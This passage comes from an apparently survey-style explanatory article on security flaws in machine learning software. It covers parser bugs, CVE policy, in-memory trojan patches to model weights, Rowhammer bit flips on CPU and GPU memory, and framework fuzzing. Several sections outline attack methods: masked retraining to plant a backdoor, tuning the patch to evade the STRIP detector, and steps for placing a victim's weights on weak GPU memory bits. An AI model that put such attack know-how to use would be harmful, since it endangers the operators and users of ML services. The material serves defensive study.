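| scikit-learn | Loses precision when it converts large numbers | Wrong predictions | None |

The team found the last bug, in the popular Python machine learning library scikit-learn, by reading the source code, because AFL didn't work with Python. Scikit-learn checks that training data and test data have the same type. But NumPy, the array library it uses, can be made to label an array "object" if it is built from a list of mixed types, and any two arrays with that label pass the check. Very large whole numbers then lose precision when converted to floating point. For example, 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992 as a 64-bit floating-point number. In the team's demonstration, a model trained on the converted numbers had drastically different coefficients.

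### No CVE for a wrong answer

All three bugs with a CVE number could crash a program or run an attacker's code. Bugs that only caused wrong answers got no CVE number, and maintainers marked many of them WONTFIX, a label for reports they don't intend to act on. The clearest example is Malheur's unchecked write, which corrupts the heap, as the three numbered bugs do, and lets an attacker control the feature matrix. Malheur's author fixed it in March 2016, but it never got a CVE number.

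Administrators and the makers of Linux distributions use CVE numbers to track which fixes they still need, so a bug without one can remain in installed copies for years after the software's developer has fixed it. Stevens and colleagues took the response as evidence that people misunderstood the threat.

Seven bugs are a small sample, though, and maintainers also neglected bugs that weren't silent. In the slides for *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues quote a reply to their report of a code-execution bug, which said of security that "currently it's not among our top priorities". A CVE number didn't guarantee a fix either. CIRCL's *CVE-2016-1516* (2017) lists the OpenCV double free with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, but Red Hat rated it low and closed its report as WONTFIX (*CVE-2016-1516 opencv*, Mariš, 2017). Gentoo, another Linux distributor, also chose WONTFIX, after a developer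 remarked in *media-libs/opencv* (Sarubbo, 2017) that the bug seemed to affect only a version that Gentoo didn't carry.

The catalogue's own rules probably contributed. As of January 2018, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* let an assigner issue a number if the report demonstrated a "negative impact". The examples were running code, gaining extra privileges or information, and denying service, followed by "etc." An assigner could also accept evidence that a mistake violated the system's security policy. A missed face in a door camera would seem to qualify, but the rules didn't list wrong output as an example.

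The current version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), is more permissive. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and corrupted output can reasonably count as lost integrity. Assigners may not base a decision solely on the product's use of machine learning, and they should lean towards assigning a number in unclear cases. Another clause generally excludes ways around "inherently imperfect detection", unless the implementation has a specific flaw. That exclusion would probably cover a photograph that fools a face detector with no such flaw, but it would not cover OpenCV's JPEG bug.

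Some bugs that produce wrong answers now get CVE numbers. The one-sentence description in NVD's *CVE-2025-46148 Detail* (2025), from the US government's vulnerability database, says that a PyTorch function that measures the distance between vectors "produces incorrect results". A program that compares faces might use such a distance to decide whether two photographs show the same person. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46150* (2025) covers inconsistent results from another PyTorch function, and Debian's *CVE-2025-46152* describes incorrect output from a third. None of the three descriptions mentions an attack.

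These bugs are hard to score. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46148* lists a small loss of integrity for the distance bug and no loss of confidentiality. The cve.org score shown beside it reverses the two, which would mean that a wrong distance leaks data but does not corrupt it. Debian's *CVE-2025-46148* lists the bug as minor and unfixed in the stable releases, although PyTorch's developers had fixed it by version 2.8. A low rating may be fair for a bug that nobody has shown how to exploit, but a single score cannot reflect that the same function can be harmless in one program and critical in another.

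People who run the CVE catalogue disagree about which AI problems belong in it. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" when its AI working group surveyed views on what should count as a vulnerability. In October 2025 the group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA holds that CVE numbers suit software components and that models mostly fall outside their scope, with a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models. The seven bugs that Stevens and colleagues reported belong in the catalogue on either view, because they were all in ordinary code.

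### Fifteen CVEs in the code beneath the frameworks

Later in 2017, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues) examined the deep learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, starting with how much code each contained.

| Framework | Lines of code | Outside packages |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | more than 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | more than 127,000 | 137 system libraries |
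| Torch7 | more than 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |

The package counts aren't comparable, because the group listed the libraries that Caffe loads but the modules that the other two import. Even Caffe, the smallest of the three, relied on well over a hundred pieces of software, most of which its developers hadn't written. A developer who designs a model on top of these packages rarely sees the lower layers, and it isn't obvious who should look after them. Stevens and colleagues had already asked whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive.

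Xiao and colleagues found dozens of flaws, mainly by fuzzing, and 15 of them received CVE numbers. Eleven of the 15 were in OpenCV, two in other image libraries, one in NumPy and one in a Python module that reads sound files. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks used rather than in the frameworks' own code. This may be partly because fuzzers are good at breaking parsers. The group warned that coverage-guided fuzzers do badly on the model itself, because almost every image takes the same path through it.

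An attacker could use the NumPy bug to stop a service without corrupting memory. When a function that pads arrays received an empty array, a variable in its loop became negative, so the loop never ended. The group used a specially made sound file to hang a sample TensorFlow program that classifies city noises. A memory-safe language would not have prevented this, since the loop stays within bounds, but a time limit on each request would have contained it.

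The most serious result was a complete takeover through an image file. A BMP file can include a palette, a list of the colours it uses, and OpenCV set aside 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes for it. The file also gives the number of colours, which OpenCV didn't check against the space available. If that number were 1,000, OpenCV would read in 4,000 bytes and write 2,976 of them past the end of the space. Xiao and colleagues used this overflow to gain the ability to write anywhere in memory. With a crafted image, they made a sample image classifier that comes with Caffe open a remote shell, which let them run commands on the machine. They don't report which of the standard protections were on.

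They also described how an attacker could use such bugs to change a classification, either by overwriting the result in memory or by hijacking the program so that it skips part of the model, but they didn't demonstrate either attack. The evidence that a memory error could falsify a learning system's output therefore still came from Malheur, with ASLR off.

### A dispute about the earlier OpenCV bugs

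Xiao and colleagues wrote that Stevens and colleagues, in the Maryland work, had not found or released any vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers confirmed. But Stevens and colleagues had written that by 27 January 2016 the OpenCV maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities and would deal with them in future releases.

Debian's records suggest how both statements could be true. In *Bug#872043* (Bonaccorso, 2017), a Debian developer complained that the people who had reported the double free weren't helping OpenCV's developers identify it and hadn't answered several reminders. He could not really test any version for it. The maintainers may well have accepted the report in 2016 and then failed to find the faulty code. Debian's *CVE-2016-1516* still lists the bug as fixed in later packages. That counts somewhat in favour of the original report, though it doesn't prove that anyone reproduced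 the attack. There is no such doubt about libarchive and Malheur, whose maintainers published fixes within months.

### Which defences worked on these bugs

For the image and archive parsers, existing remedies worked much as they do in a browser or mail server. OpenCV's developers fixed one group of bugs with a function that checks an image's size before the library allocates memory for it. The function checks that the width and height are each above zero and below a limit. It then multiplies them as 64-bit numbers, to avoid an integer overflow, and checks the product against a separate limit.

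Such repairs can take years to reach users. In October 2021, Debian released *DLA-2799-1 opencv*, an update for an older release. It fixed the double free that Stevens and colleagues had reported and eight of the eleven OpenCV bugs from Xiao and colleagues. The update came four years after the second paper and more than five after the first reports.

An operator who can't wait can filter the inputs. Stevens and colleagues took 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, tried to open each with the Python Image Library, and rejected any that failed to load. Only 7 got through, or 0.22% (the paper misprints this as 0.0022%). Six got past Flickr, Yahoo's photo service. These figures seem inconsistent with a remark elsewhere in the paper that most of the crashing images are valid pictures. They also come from images that AFL made without trying to pass the filter, and an attacker needs only one image that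 passes.

The altered face photograph passed the filter because it is a correctly formed JPEG file. The filter checks only that some other program can open the file, but the attack depends on two programs producing different images from it. It would be better for the filter to pass on the pixels it decoded and discard the original file, so that OpenCV never parses it. Xiao and colleagues noticed the same kind of discrepancy between frameworks and desktop image viewers. They worried about training data, since a person checking the pictures in a viewer would not see what the model was learning from.

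W^X, ASLR and CFI all make it harder to turn the BMP overflow into a remote shell. Running the parser as a separate process with few rights would help more, because a stray write there could not reach the feature matrix or the model's scores in another address space. The parser could still output the wrong pixels, though. A memory-safe language would have prevented the four heap errors in the Maryland list, including the one in Malheur, but not the JPEG bug or the two losses of precision. Accepting pictures only from a built-in camera also lowers the risk, as Xiao and colleagues note, unless someone tampers with the sensor or impersonates it to the server.

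Sorting bugs by whether they crash, a habit from classical memory-safety research, transferred badly to machine learning software. Xiao and colleagues labelled eight of their 15 CVEs "crash". Univention's *Errata ID 470* (2018), a Linux vendor's list of OpenCV repairs, describes at least four of those eight as buffer overflows or invalid writes. One of the four is in the function that decodes BMP pixels, which Xiao and colleagues also use to show how an attacker might overwrite a classification. The label records what happened on the tester's input, where the write hit memory that the program needed to keep running. With a different file, the same bug might change a score without crashing the program.

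## 2018 to 2026: changing a model's weights in memory

An attacker who corrupts a weight can falsify every answer until the operator reloads the model. Few researchers studied such attacks at first. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) collected 52 papers on threats to machine learning systems. Of these, 30 dealt with models, 15 with data and only 7 with the underlying systems.

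Some of the attacks use software to write to the weights. Others exploit a weakness in the memory chips and need no software bug.

### Finding the weights in a running program

In 2018 Norwitz and Kim demonstrated Windows malware that rewrites a neural network's weights while the network is in use (*StuxNNet*, a student project at Columbia University). In 2020 a larger group that included both of them developed the attack further and added a Linux version (Costales, Mao and colleagues, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*).

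The attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's machine as an administrator (root, on Linux). They must also know the model's exact weights, which are easier to learn if the model comes inside a product. Norwitz and Kim suggest that an attacker could buy a Windows computer to study its malware detector, or a Tesla to study its steering software.

Linux presents each process's memory as a file that root can read and write. The malware scans this file for the first eight bytes of a layer's weights. Eight bytes can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and a 16 GB process has about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ places where a match could start, so the chance of a false match in random memory would be about one in a billion. Real weights are less random, since most lie between −1 and 1 and have similar leading bits, but Costales and colleagues found that eight bytes worked very well in practice. A layer's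 weights sit in one block, so the rest of them come directly after these eight bytes.

ASLR barely hinders this search, because the attacker can read all of the program's memory.

### Retraining a few weights

The crudest attack sets the weights to zero or scrambles them, which breaks the model, and users soon notice. The Columbia group was more interested in a trojan, also called a backdoor. A model with a trojan answers normally unless the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants.

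People had built trojans before by retraining a whole model. Here that would mean sending the victim's machine a patch as large as the model, up to 184 MB in the group's tests, and intrusion detection systems look for unusual traffic of that kind. Costales and colleagues therefore used masked retraining, which allows only a few weights to change:

1. The attacker copies some of the training examples, adds the trigger to each copy and changes its label to the desired answer. The copies amounted to 20% of the data for the PDF detector and 50% for a steering model.
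2. For every weight, the attacker computes the average gradient over the combined data. The gradient measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in that weight.
3. In each layer, the attacker selects the *k* weights with the largest gradients, or the run of *k* neighbouring weights with the largest total. A run is easier to install because the malware can overwrite it in one go.
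4. The attacker retrains the model on the combined data but lets only the selected weights move.

If Δ is the change to the weights, each step of the retraining computes

Δ ← Δ − *η*(*g* × *m*),

where *g* is the gradient, *η* sets the size of the step, and the mask *m* is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. The final Δ is the patch.

Norwitz and Kim had also tried adding a penalty for each weight that changed, so that retraining would determine which weights stayed the same. Their demonstration changed 427 of the 107,400 weights in a detector of malicious PDF files. The patch was about 2 KB, compared with about 1 MB for the saved model.

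### Four models

Costales and colleagues called a patch effective if accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by no more than five percentage points and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. A highly effective patch had to lose less than one point and work more than 95% of the time. They tested four models, with these results for runs of 100 weights in every layer:

| Model | Total weights | Weights changed, at most | Trigger and intended answer | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, before and after | Trigger success, before and after |
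|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detector | 107,400 | 400 | Author field of length 5 and two images: "harmless" | 96.54%, 95.73% | 54.07%, 97.26% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,273,504 | 400 | Four bright pixels: "5" | 99.24%, 98.24% | 8.93%, 98.60% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 45,879,482 | 3,200 | Small pixel pattern: "dog" | 95.01%, 92.94% | 9.89%, 96.96% |
| Steering angle | 2,115,422 | 1,000 | 64 pixels in a corner: turn right | 98.05%, 99.98% | 33.16%, 99.93% |

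Some patches were much smaller. For the PDF detector, changing one run of ten weights in the first layer was effective, with 95.50% accuracy on ordinary files and 93.02% on triggered ones. Ten weights take 40 bytes, fewer than many of the overflows in the previous sections wrote. For the photograph classifier, the group found an effective patch of 1,000 weights in four layers, or 0.002% of the total. Changing runs of the same size in random positions raised the trigger's success to only 82%, compared with 91% for the selected runs.

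The steering result is less impressive than it looks because the group counted any angle within 30 degrees of the right one as correct, so a model could score well while steering badly. The trigger was meant to produce an angle of 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees, so anything between about 16 and 76 degrees counted as a success. Accuracy on ordinary images rose after the attack because any further training improved the original model.

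An attacker needs little of the original training data. With 1% of it, and runs of 1,000 weights per layer, the group made effective patches for three of the models. The patch for the PDF detector fell just short, with a trigger that worked 89.37% of the time. Synthetic data worked much worse. When Norwitz and Kim used it, the PDF detector's accuracy on ordinary files fell to 59%, which its users would surely notice.

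### What a root attacker gains

An attacker with root access already controls the machine, and could edit the model file, replace the program or alter its answers after it produces them. This raises the question of why an attacker would use gradients and masks to change the weights in memory.

Costales and colleagues reply that a patch is harder to detect and understand. It doesn't change the program's code or anything on disk. Analysts who find malicious code can eventually work out what it does, but nobody has a reliable way to determine the purpose of a few hundred altered weights. The malware also doesn't have to stay after it has changed the weights, because anyone who then presents the trigger to the model sets off the attack.

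The group also tested the patch against STRIP, a method for detecting triggers while a model runs. STRIP blends each input with random pictures and measures how much the model's answer varies. Blending soon makes an ordinary digit unrecognisable, but a trigger tends to produce the same answer whatever is mixed in, so unusually steady answers suggest a trigger. The researchers added terms to the retraining that kept the average and spread of this variation close to their original values. On the digit classifier, the trigger still worked 95.16% of the time and accuracy on ordinary digits was 97.36%, but STRIP could no longer distinguish inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones.

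These replies are only partly convincing. An operator who suspects tampering can compare the weights in memory with a clean copy, see exactly which ones changed and reload the model without understanding the patch. Assessing the damage remains hard, because the operator may never learn which inputs the attacker meant to affect. The malware also has to get onto the machine, and analysts can study it if they catch it there.

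Ashley Kim's master's thesis at MIT, *The impact of platform vulnerabilities in AI systems* (2020), describes an attack that starts without root access. Kim used a memory error in a third-party library to attack Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit, a deep learning framework, and made it misclassify an input as the attacker chose. Xiao and colleagues had described such an attack in 2017 but had not carried it out, and the Maryland group had altered the grouping of malware samples rather than a neural network's output. Kim's result shows that the memory errors researchers had been finding in image parsers and similar libraries can be enough to control what a model outputs. The older defences fit this kind of attack best, since a bounds check in the library would stop it at the first step.

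### One flipped bit

Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory without exploiting a software bug. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, so a program that accesses one row often enough between two refreshes can change a bit in a neighbouring row. The number of accesses required has fallen as cells have shrunk. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power memory in phones.

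The attacker cannot write a value of their choice this way, but one bit may be enough. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Unless the exponent bits are all zeros or all ones, its size is

(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The number 0.5 has exponent 126, or 01111110 in binary, and fraction zero. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other bits do far less:

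| Bit that flips | Bytes, highest first | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3F 00 00 00 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 3F 00 00 01 | 0.50000006 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 3F 80 00 00 | 1 |
| Sign bit | BF 00 00 00 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 7F 00 00 00 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2. Most weights fall in that range, so an attacker usually needs to flip the bit from 0 to 1. Suppose the altered weight belongs to a filter that multiplies 27 pixel values by 27 weights and adds up the products. A pixel value of 0.3 now contributes about 5 × 10³⁷ to the sum, which makes the other 26 products negligible, and later layers use the result.

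*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated such flips in image classifiers. Lin and colleagues report that a single flip in the top exponent bit could reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. One reason many weights are not vulnerable is that common networks replace negative sums with zero, which can cancel the effect of a huge negative number.

Bit flips do less damage to models with 8-bit integer weights. Flipping the top bit of such a weight shifts it by 128 steps on a scale of 256, which is a large error but not large enough to outweigh the effect of all the other weights. Attackers generally had to flip many bits to ruin these models.

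A bit flip can also plant a backdoor. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), better known as OneFlip, Li, Meng and colleagues looked for a last-layer weight that one flip would enlarge only moderately, then designed a trigger that strongly activates the input to that weight. The enlarged weight has little effect on ordinary pictures, but together with the trigger it pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. Unlike Costales and colleagues, who had to retrain the weights to fit the trigger, they fitted the trigger to the weight that the hardware could change.

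### Flips in the code around the model

The code that runs a model is also in memory, and corrupting one instruction can do as much damage as corrupting one weight. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacked a mathematical library that several frameworks share. Flipping one bit in the library's code reduced models to guessing, and the attacker did not need to know anything about the weights.

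Compilers can also turn a model into a standalone program, with its layers written out as machine instructions. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, presented in 2025, tested 16 such programs, made by two compilers from three large models and three datasets. On DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced the programs' accuracy to the level of random guessing, according to the abstract reprinted by Security Boulevard (2026). Some of the programs came from models with low-precision weights, which earlier attacks could have needed 23 times as many flips to disable. Storing weights as integers limits the damage from a flip in a weight, but it doesn't protect the program's instructions.

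A bit flip in a code page is worse for the older defences than a changed weight. W^X forbids writing to a code page, but the attacker can flip the bit without writing to that page. CFI assumes that the program's code cannot change, so a flip could in principle alter the instructions that perform its checks. The processor can therefore run altered instructions while both defences work as designed.

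### Rowhammer on graphics memory

These attacks targeted the main memory of ordinary computers, while the weights of most large models are in GPU memory. GPU memory seemed a harder target because Nvidia doesn't reveal how addresses map to rows, each access takes about four times as long as on a CPU, and the rows are refreshed more often.

Lin and colleagues overcame these obstacles on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They timed memory accesses to find rows in the same bank, and ran many GPU threads in parallel to reach about 500,000 accesses per refresh period, five times the rate of a single thread. The memory has a built-in defence, Target Row Refresh, which tracks frequently used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It could track only 16 rows per bank, so access patterns using 17 or more rows bypassed it.

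They found eight weak bits in the four banks they tested. To use one, an attacker has to get the victim's weights into the right place:

1. The attacker rents time on a GPU that another customer also uses, and searches their own memory for bits that flip.
2. They free the block that contains a weak bit but keep the rows around it.
3. The victim's program loads its model. The memory manager in the experiment reuses freed blocks at once, so some of the weights land on the weak bit.
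4. The attacker repeatedly accesses the surrounding rows until the bit flips.

The team tried this on five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. In that format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. For each model, they made 50 attempts in about half an hour, moving the weights by a random distance each time, and reported the lowest accuracy. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other four models also fell to about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among the dataset's 1,000 categories.

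The reported results are the worst of 50 attempts, but eight attempts were enough for the average loss to exceed 99% of the original accuracy. The damage depended on where in a weight the weak bit happened to fall. Of the four weak bits tested, the two that fell on the top exponent bit ruined every model, and the two that fell in the fraction had almost no effect. None of the eight weak bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the jump from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ didn't occur in this experiment.

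The attack also requires that the victim share the GPU with the attacker and that the card's error correction be off. The team saw no bit flips on an A100, which is a server GPU with a different kind of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. Any operator who looks at the answers would notice an accuracy of 0.1%. The experiment demonstrates sabotage, which is easier than planting a hidden backdoor.

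### From weights to the whole machine

Later attacks on GPUs, including GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach in 2026, targeted page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can reach. An attacker who corrupts a page-table entry can gain access to other programs' GPU memory. The attacker is then no longer limited by where the weak bits are, and could in principle install a whole patch of the kind Costales and colleagues designed.

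*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack from the GPU to the host computer. Many computers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the compromised GPU writes only to buffers that the IOMMU lets it use, but these belong to Nvidia's driver, which trusts their contents. The altered values trigger memory errors in the driver, which the attacker uses to gain root access. The Hacker News adds that GPUBreach can also leak cryptographic keys and lower a model's accuracy. According to Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the other two attacks could not take over a host with the IOMMU enabled.

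The final stage of GPUBreach relies on an ordinary memory error in driver code. Bounds checks could stop the attack at that stage, provided that the GPU could not also overwrite the bounds. They would not protect the models, because the attacker already controls the GPU's memory by then.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that the hardware uses to correct errors. Nvidia's workstation cards appear to keep one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two. If three or more bits flip, the hardware may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

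ECC stopped GPUHammer completely because all the attack's bit flips were isolated. On the A6000, ECC used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. That overhead is about the most developers have usually accepted for a security feature. ECC is off by default on these cards.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause many more flips in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks made as many accesses to decoy rows, which divert Target Row Refresh, as to the rows next to the target. Repeating the accesses to those neighbouring rows doesn't help by itself, because the GPU merges repeated requests into one, so the team spread the requests over separate groups of threads and different parts of the row. They also found that Target Row Refresh acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which left time to concentrate on the rows next to the target. On the A6000, the count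 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte in GPUHammer to 114,488. An A5000 produced 377,552.

With so many flips, some fall close together. Across four models of card, with ECC off, the team found 387 groups of 16 bytes that contained two flipped bits and 2 groups that contained three. With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops all work on the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. An attacker could therefore keep a shared card out of service for up to a quarter of the time.

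The team also became root on the A6000 with ECC on. They exploited the rare triple flips, as well as a delay of about 10 milliseconds between detecting a double flip and shutting down the GPU, during which programs can still use the corrupted data. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says this takeover worked on all four cards. The paper reports it only for the A6000, because the team rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on.

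ECC still gives weights considerable protection. The four cards produced about 189,000 flips in the tested banks, and only two groups of 16 bytes had the three flips that ECC can miss. To change a weight silently, an attacker would need such a group to contain a useful weight, and the miscorrected value would have to be harmful. The Next Web warns of "a wrong weight nobody will find", which is possible but much less likely than a crash. The 10-millisecond delay before the GPU shuts down helps an attacker change a page table, which requires corrupted data only briefly, but a model gives few wrong answers in that time.

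ECC also restores a warning sign, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. After GPUThor, Nvidia advised customers to monitor these counts, enable ECC and the IOMMU, and review how they share GPUs. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, told its members that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that a driver update would not fully solve the problem. It also noted that GPUThor had no CVE number.

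### Which defences protect the weights

The older defences watch what a program does. In two of the three attacks below, the program does nothing wrong.

| Defence | Root attacker overwrites weights | Memory error in a library | Rowhammer flips a weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | No effect | Prevents it | No effect | Rewriting the library |
| CFI | No effect | No effect if only data changes | No effect | 16% slower on average in the original version |
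| Read-only pages | Delays it at most | Prevents it unless the attacker can change permissions | No effect | Almost none |
| ECC | No effect | No effect | Corrects single flips | 3% to 10% slower, 6.5% of memory |
| Checksum over the weights | Detects it unless the attacker disables the check | Detects it at the next check | Detects it at the next check | One extra read of the weights per check |

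Data-flow integrity caught the altered number in the two-number classifier, but it does not detect a weight changed by a bit flip or by another process. It records which of the program's instructions last wrote each value, and neither kind of change updates that record. The loader is still listed as the last writer, so the weight passes the check. Data space randomization does not protect against bit flips either. If it masks values with exclusive-or, as is usual, flipping a bit in the masked weight flips the same bit in the real one.

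Norwitz and Kim listed read-only pages as a possible defence for the weights of a model in service. Costales and colleagues expected them to block the Linux attack, except while the program loads the weights, and noted that an attacker inside the process could restore write permission. Their expectation was probably too optimistic if the attacker has root. Linux normally lets a privileged process write through the memory file even to read-only pages, because debuggers rely on it. Read-only pages are effective against stray writes from a faulty library and add little overhead. They don't stop Rowhammer, because the attacker accesses only their own rows and never writes to the victim's page.

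Separating customers works better against Rowhammer. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer different memory channels, and its confidential computing mode gives a customer the whole GPU. Lin and colleagues explain that either arrangement blocks the GPUHammer attack by keeping the attacker's rows out of the victim's memory banks. However, both limit how freely providers can share their hardware.

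A checksum can detect a change to the weights, whatever caused it. After loading the model, the server computes a short value from all the weights, then repeats the calculation at intervals and compares the results. Lin and colleagues mention checksums among several proposed defences but don't measure their overhead. A language model reads all its weights to produce each token, and a check reads them all once, so checking after every 500 tokens would increase the reading of weights by about 0.2%. Computing the checksum adds further work, and a cryptographic checksum takes more than a simple one.

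A simple checksum is enough to catch random faults, but not an attacker who chooses the new values. If the checksum is just the sum of the weights, changing 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.75 and 0 leaves it the same. A cryptographic hash detects such changes, as long as the attacker can't alter the stored hash or the program that checks it. An attacker with root can alter both, so the check would have to run somewhere that root on the server can't reach. Checking the model file when it loads doesn't catch any of these attacks, because they all change the copy in memory afterwards.

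A checksum also detects a change only at the next check, and the server may have sent wrong answers by then. The server could hold each answer until a check has passed, but users would wait longer, and a careful attacker might restore the old weights before the check. A simple range test could run more often and would catch a weight of 32,768 in a model whose weights normally stay below 2, but it would miss the patches from Columbia if their altered weights stayed within the normal range.

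## 2020 to 2026: automated testing of frameworks

Some attacks on models begin with a memory error in a library, which the developers could have fixed if they had found it first. Fuzzing had found many such errors in image parsers by 2017. But that year Xiao and colleagues warned that coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL do badly on a model's arithmetic because it runs the same code for almost every input.

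*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes a PyTorch function, `_remove_batch_dim`, that didn't check its axis argument. The function takes a tensor, an axis, a size and a fourth argument that selects which branch runs. In the vulnerable branch, it copies the tensor's shape into a list and inserts the size at the position given by the axis. For a tensor of shape (3, 4), axis 0 and size 5, the result is (5, 3, 4). Each entry in the list takes 8 bytes, so with axis −1,000 the function would write the size 8,000 bytes before the start of the list. An attacker who controlled the axis and the size could write a chosen number at a chosen distance from the list.

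The harmless call and the dangerous one run the same lines of this function, as does a call with any other twelve numbers in the tensor. Coverage therefore cannot identify the axis as the argument to change.

A fuzzer that changes bytes at random often doesn't reach the framework's native (C++ or GPU) code. It supplies text where the function needs a tensor, or a tensor with the wrong number of dimensions, and the framework rejects the call.

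*TensorFuzz* (2018) replaced code coverage with a measure designed for neural networks. It found numerical errors and cases where a network and its low-precision version gave different outputs. These are faults in models rather than memory errors in the framework.

### How IvySyn works

IvySyn, built mainly at Brown University, dispenses with coverage and relies on types. C++ requires a programmer to declare the type of every argument, so the framework's own source code already lists what each native function accepts. The tool works in six steps:

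1. It lists the native functions. PyTorch declares them in a single file, with their argument types. In TensorFlow, each one is a C++ class derived from a common parent.
2. It renames each function and puts a wrapper with the old name in its place.
3. It runs the framework developers' own tests. When a test calls a wrapped function, fuzzing starts there, with the rest of the program already in a suitable state.
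4. For each argument, the wrapper prepares a pool of awkward values of the right type. The pools include tensors with a dimension of size zero, tensors with up to 15 dimensions, very large positive and negative numbers, empty lists and 300-character strings. The wrapper then calls the original function with one combination after another, for up to 20 minutes.
5. If the process crashes, a log holds the number of the last combination, from which IvySyn recreates the arguments.
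6. IvySyn translates those arguments into Python, looks up which Python function leads to the native one, and writes a short program that makes the call.

The last step matters to maintainers, who would otherwise have to work out whether anyone can reach the faulty code from Python at all.

IvySyn tested 1,159 native functions and crashed 184 of them, 103 in TensorFlow and 81 in PyTorch. It then generated Python programs that reproduced 86 of the TensorFlow crashes and 49 of the PyTorch ones, taking under three seconds in total. Most of the PyTorch crashes it could not reproduce were in functions with no Python equivalent. As a result of this testing, the frameworks' developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers.

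Christou and colleagues compared IvySyn with Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, on 308 TensorFlow functions. Over five runs, Atheris crashed 47 of the functions when it had to guess the argument types and 64 when the researchers supplied them. IvySyn crashed 80, and each of its runs took about 9 hours, compared with about 85 for Atheris. Supplying the types therefore helped Atheris considerably, but coverage guidance rarely led it to a crash that IvySyn had missed. The comparison favours IvySyn somewhat, because the researchers chose its awkward input values after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow CVEs, which helps it wherever programmers repeat old mistakes.

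### Sorting the crashes

A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could do anything more than stop the program. To find out, the team used AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that makes a program check its own memory accesses. It surrounds each block of memory with forbidden bytes and keeps freed blocks forbidden for a while. Before each read or write, the program checks a map of which bytes are allowed. If the access touches a forbidden byte, the program stops and reports the faulty instruction. The checks roughly double the running time, so developers use them in testing and rarely in production.

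The 135 Python programs divide as follows:

| Cause of the crash | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own check ended the process | 56 | 0 |
| Arithmetic exception, such as division by zero | 4 | 16 |
| Null pointer (an address of zero) | 18 | 10 |
| Other invalid read | 6 | 16 |
| Other invalid write | 2 | 3 |
| In GPU code, which AddressSanitizer can't analyse | 0 | 4 |

Only the 27 other invalid reads and writes, a fifth of the total, might let an attacker leak or change memory. One was in a TensorFlow function that measures how many edits separate two pieces of text. The function checked that a position was below the end of the output array but not that it was at least zero. A negative position therefore made it write a result before the start of the array, and the fix added a single comparison to prevent this.

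The CVE numbers are distributed differently. Of the 39, 22 were assigned to crashes in which TensorFlow detected an error and aborted. These crashes can take down a service but do not corrupt memory.

Christou and colleagues define the attacker much as the classical research did, as someone who uses memory errors to tamper with code pointers or data pointers, which leaves out changes to a model's weights. They mention that a stray write could also alter a program's data flow, but IvySyn doesn't search for that and records a bug only when the process crashes. If an unchecked axis causes a number to be written into a neighbouring tensor and the program keeps running, IvySyn tries the next combination of inputs. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues had deliberately made programs crash when they produced wrong answers, but someone has to know the right answer, which is impractical for more than a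 thousand functions.

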